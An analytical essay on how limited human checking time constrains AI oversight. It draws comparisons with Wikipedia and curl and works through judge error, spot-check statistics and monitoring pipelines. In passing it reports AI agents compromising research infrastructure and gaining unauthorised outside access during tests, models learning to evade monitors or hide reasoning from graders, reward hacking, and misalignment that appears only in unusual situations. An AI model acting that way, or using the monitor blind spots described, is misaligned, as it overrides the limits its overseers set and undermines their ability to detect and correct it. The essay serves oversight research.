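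Laboratories can also pay their judges. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where they produced some 133 million exchanges with its models between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By comparison, arXiv has a few hundred moderators. But laboratories can hire people with general judgement more easily than people with rare expertise, and Anthropic still ran short of people who could validate the vulnerabilities its models found.

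A Wikipedia author may ignore a request for evidence, but a model will answer every time. Its developer can therefore require quotations from sources or a list of every file changed, and have software reject any work without them. The developer can also train the model to produce work that people check quickly and correctly. But training can also have the opposite effect, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment, where the model wrote programs that were hard to read, so the developer has to test whether judges make fewer mistakes.

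Finally, an AI lab can keep a model from the public until people have finished checking it, whereas flaws in curl are already on billions of devices when someone reports them. In summer 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Delaying a release doesn't protect the lab itself, though. In July, OpenAI had to shut down part of its training system after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

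### How a judge's mistakes spread

If readers on Stack Overflow upvote more wrong answers, the harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of mistaken votes. But when a model is trained on judges' decisions, a small increase in their mistakes can change its behaviour completely.

Suppose a model gets a set of questions on which its best guess is right half the time. It can admit that it doesn't know, which judges approve of 60% of the time, or it can state its guess confidently. If judges approve of every right guess and some of the wrong ones, then

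approval of confident guesses = 0.5 + 0.5 × share of wrong guesses that judges approve

Careful judges who approve 10% of wrong guesses would approve confident guessing 55% of the time, so training would favour admitting ignorance. Hurried judges who approve 30% of wrong guesses would approve confident guessing 65% of the time, so training would push the model towards guessing on all these questions. The change happens when judges approve 20% of wrong guesses. Real training is messier, but a developer can't assume that slightly worse judging will produce only a slightly worse model.

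A laboratory's output may also come from a single model, so the same mistake can appear in thousands of places. If the model misunderstands how a library handles dates, every program it writes with that library may contain the fault. The repetition can help judges, because once they find the fault, the developer can correct it everywhere, while a curl maintainer has to explain the same mistake to each new reporter. But if judges tend to miss that kind of fault, they may miss it in every program.

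People who want to hide generated text from Wikipedia's editors have to learn its signs and remove them, but training can teach a model to hide things without anyone intending it. If a developer penalises whatever a monitor flags, the model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the bad behaviour or by doing it in a way the monitor doesn't detect, and both earn the same reward. Anthropic modified the classifier in its training environments to avoid giving models a reason to evade it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) explains that the company has to deal with the same problem in its own monitoring.

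In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for exposing its models' written reasoning to grading "quite a lot". A model graded on its reasoning may learn to leave out whatever a grader would dislike, and people who read the reasoning later would then learn less from it. A laboratory therefore needs some checks whose results it never uses in training.

### Pressure not to slow down

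Curl's volunteers could stop accepting vulnerability reports for a month because nobody was competing to take their place, but an AI laboratory that holds back a model to check it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A rule that binds every laboratory removes that disadvantage. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and for AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

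Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. One is that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy drops the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it can't show that risks are under control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that the company can do more to raise industry standards if it stays at the frontier, and listed costly choices it had made for safety, such as delaying its Mythos model.

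Both companies paused some work in 2026 after security incidents, so competition doesn't make slowing down impossible. But a growing backlog of unread code or unexamined alerts is a much less visible reason to stop.

### Human review inside AI companies

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not how much of their work was useful. If a researcher needed an hour to check each day of an agent's work, checking would take about 3 hours of every working day.

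Agent use has grown quickly since then. In August, the median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, puts the figure at $2,400. If agents' working time had grown in proportion, spending an hour checking each agent-day of work would now take more than 12 hours a day. Some of the extra money may have gone on more expensive models rather than more working time, and nobody has to check every abandoned attempt. Still, a researcher who could check everything in August may no longer be able to.

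OpenAI found that over half of the tasks that agents completed successfully, and that would take a person 4–8 hours, needed at least one human intervention. For tasks of 2–4 hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. An intervention shows that someone was paying attention, but it may only have been a reply to an agent's question. As interventions become rarer, people have to rely more on checking the finished work, and these figures don't measure how well they do that.

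Academic scientists also don't follow up on much of what AI produces. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT and found that they asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests. They did this more often when a request needed greater expertise, which is a sensible use of limited time. Some presumably checked other answers outside the chat, which the study couldn't measure.

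Claude writes most of Anthropic's new code. Pull request reviews are one of the company's safeguards, but an earlier Anthropic risk report describes them as AI-assisted, so it is unclear how much of the code a person reads.

At OpenAI, code changes appear to have grown much faster than experiments. In the forum post *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026) interprets the November charts as showing that lines of code per contributor rose roughly eightfold, while experiments per researcher nearly levelled off. Checking could be holding experiments back, but a shortage of computing power would produce the same pattern.

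The best evidence that human review isn't slowing research comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. Cotra estimates that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten to have this effect, and Anthropic's staff informally put the multiplier at about twelve. The number of human researchers is growing no faster than before. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

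This could mean that people at Anthropic can check what matters in the time they have, or that they check less because skipping a review saves time immediately and any harm may come later. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. Curl, by contrast, publishes even false reports once it has closed them.

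### Who follows up on alerts

Companies also use AI to watch their agents for signs of sabotage, cheating or attempts to escape controls. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes such monitors as the main oversight of agents inside AI companies. OpenAI's system has four automated layers. Probes look for warning signs in a model's internal activity, a second model reviews what the agent did, an investigative agent looks into suspicious cases, and a further automated investigation follows. People respond after the last layer.

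About 50 agent trajectories (records of an agent's actions on a task) reach manual human review at Anthropic each week, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). People can read that many carefully, but whether 50 is enough depends on how many serious cases the automated stages wrongly dismiss, which the weekly count doesn't measure.

METR has doubts about those earlier stages. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public report led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the report suggested. They describe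 their review as relatively lightweight, and it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the quality of monitoring will matter more as models improve.

An alert is also useless if nobody receives it. The Next Web reports that for eleven months, the classifiers that should have stopped Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on its human feedback platforms, and flagged conversations there never reached review. After the cybersecurity incidents described below, Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them.

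### The case against the comparison

Someone could accept all this and still think that Wikipedia's and curl's troubles have little bearing on AI oversight. Strangers flooded volunteers with work because they could collect a bug bounty or improve their CVs and had little to lose, but a laboratory's own model doesn't submit work for those reasons. Much of the worst work also came from models that are now obsolete, and the slop sent to curl soon disappeared when better models arrived. If the problem is a lack of money, a tenth of the $2,400 that OpenAI's median researcher uses each day would buy two hours of an outside expert's time at $120 an hour.

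Training also doesn't require people to judge every output, whereas a maintainer has to decide on every pull request. A reward model can learn from a small sample, as one did when people judged less than 1% of a simulated robot's behavior. And AI research probably wouldn't be going twice as fast if human attention were as scarce as the volunteers' experience suggests.

The point about strangers is largely right. Bans, endorsements and account ages help a maintainer judge who sent the work, but they don't help a laboratory judge its own model. The point about better models is only partly right. Curl's maintainers found that better reports can mean more work for them. A laboratory whose model improves should expect fewer foolish mistakes and more output that deserves serious attention.

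Money helps most where outside experts can judge the work. For a laboratory's own research code, the people who understand it best are often the researchers who asked for it, and every hour they spend checking reduces the time that AI saves them. Fast research doesn't show that people are catching mistakes, since an open-source project that merged every contribution unread would also look very productive for a while.

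The point about sampling is the strongest, but it applies to training. When an agent changes a company's code or uses its systems, someone has to allow or stop each action, just as a maintainer has to merge or decline each change. The volunteers' experience is therefore most relevant to AI agents' work inside companies, and less relevant to the ratings used to train them.

### What spot checks can find

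A laboratory that can't check everything can still check a random sample with care. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is harmful and a reviewer examines 300 items chosen at random. Each has a 99.9% chance of being harmless, so the chance of finding at least one harmful item is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The reviewer will find no harmful items about three times in four. A clean sample of 300 shows with 95% confidence only that the harmful share is below about 1%, because if 1% of items were harmful, the chance of 300 clean checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If the model produced a million items that week, nearly 10,000 could still be harmful.

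| Harmful share | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every harmful item they examine. If reviewers miss 40% of those items, about as often as Kabir and colleagues' participants missed wrong answers, the 26% falls to 16%. At that miss rate, 300 clean checks show only that the harmful share is below about 1.7%.

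Spot checks work much better for measuring average quality than for catching rare severe harm. If 20% of programs have ordinary bugs, a random sample of 300 will usually give an estimate between about 15% and 25%, which is precise enough to show if the share later doubles. The sample can stay the same size however much the model produces. Ordinary bugs also do damage roughly in proportion to their number, so an estimate of the share is most of what a manager needs. With rare severe harm, one item can matter more than all the others together, and the sample will almost certainly miss it.

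Anthropic's search for serious incidents shows how rare such items can be. In four cases during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, or records of what models did, which found the same four incidents and no others as serious. If each incident filled one transcript, someone reading at random would need to read about 254 million transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding at least one incident.

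The company instead ran a simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. People would have needed more than 150,000 hours to review them at a minute each. The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

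A search can't find incidents in records it leaves out. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed one of the four incidents because the company had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. It discovered the gap while collecting transcripts to share with METR for an outside check.

Automated monitors can direct people to the riskiest items. Suppose a million items include 1,000 harmful ones, and a monitor flags 10,000 items, 900 of them harmful. A reviewer who samples the flagged items will find that about 1 in 11 is harmful. The other 100 harmful items are among the 990,000 unflagged ones, roughly 1 in 10,000, so a random check of 300 unflagged items has only a 3% chance of finding any. Reviewers can therefore learn quickly what share of the monitor's alarms are false, but very little about what it misses.

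False alarms use up reviewers' time as well. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which an AI auditor caught about 98% of reward hacking, but auditors raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At 15 minutes per alarm, reviewers would spend 750 of every 1,250 hours on false alarms. That share would be higher where misbehaviour is rarer than in the study's material.

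A model may also misbehave only in unusual situations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that such context-dependent misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. A random sample consists mostly of ordinary situations, so a laboratory also has to create unusual ones in tests. Those tests are less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. Reviewers should examine every action that could do severe harm before the model takes it, or the laboratory should make such actions impossible.

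### Designing oversight around limited checking time

A laboratory should first cap its models' output at what people can check, as arXiv tries to do with its monthly limit. The cap should be somewhat below reviewers' full capacity, because waits lengthen well before reviewers are fully occupied. It needs to apply only to work that requires a human decision. If agents try fifty versions of a change and discard forty-nine, nobody has to review the discarded versions unless the attempts themselves could do harm.

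The model should then supply evidence that a person can check quickly, as Wiki Education's authors do when they quote the passage behind each claim. The evidence has to be hard to produce for bad work, which rules out polished explanations and tests that the model wrote for itself. A quotation is better because software can confirm that it appears in the source, so a person only has to judge whether it supports the claim. Even good evidence doesn't show what the model left out, so judges still need some time to look beyond it.

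Laboratories also need to decide in advance what happens to work that nobody has checked. When checkers are overloaded, such work gets through on Stack Overflow but stays out of projects where a maintainer has to approve each change. Code that can wait should stay out until someone approves it. In training, developers can discard outputs that judges had no time to examine rather than treat them as approved. Anthropic's feedback platforms kept working when the classifiers didn't run, and the company took eleven months to correct this. If the platforms had stopped responding without a working classifier, contractors would have noticed on the first day.

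A strict rule that work must wait for approval blocks good work whenever reviewers fall behind. Staff may then press for exceptions, or approve work unread to clear the queue, which defeats the purpose of the rule.

A laboratory should measure how long each check takes and how many errors its judges miss as their workload grows. No volunteer community has done this systematically, although curl's published reports come close for time. The laboratory could mix items with known faults into the ordinary queue, much as OpenAI's contractors inserted bugs to test CriticGPT. If judges missed 10 of 100 planted faults in quiet weeks and 25 of 100 in busy ones, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the laboratory could lower its cap on their workload before using the busy weeks' verdicts in training. The planted faults should resemble the subtle ones that judges most need to catch,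 and judges shouldn't be able to tell which items are tests.
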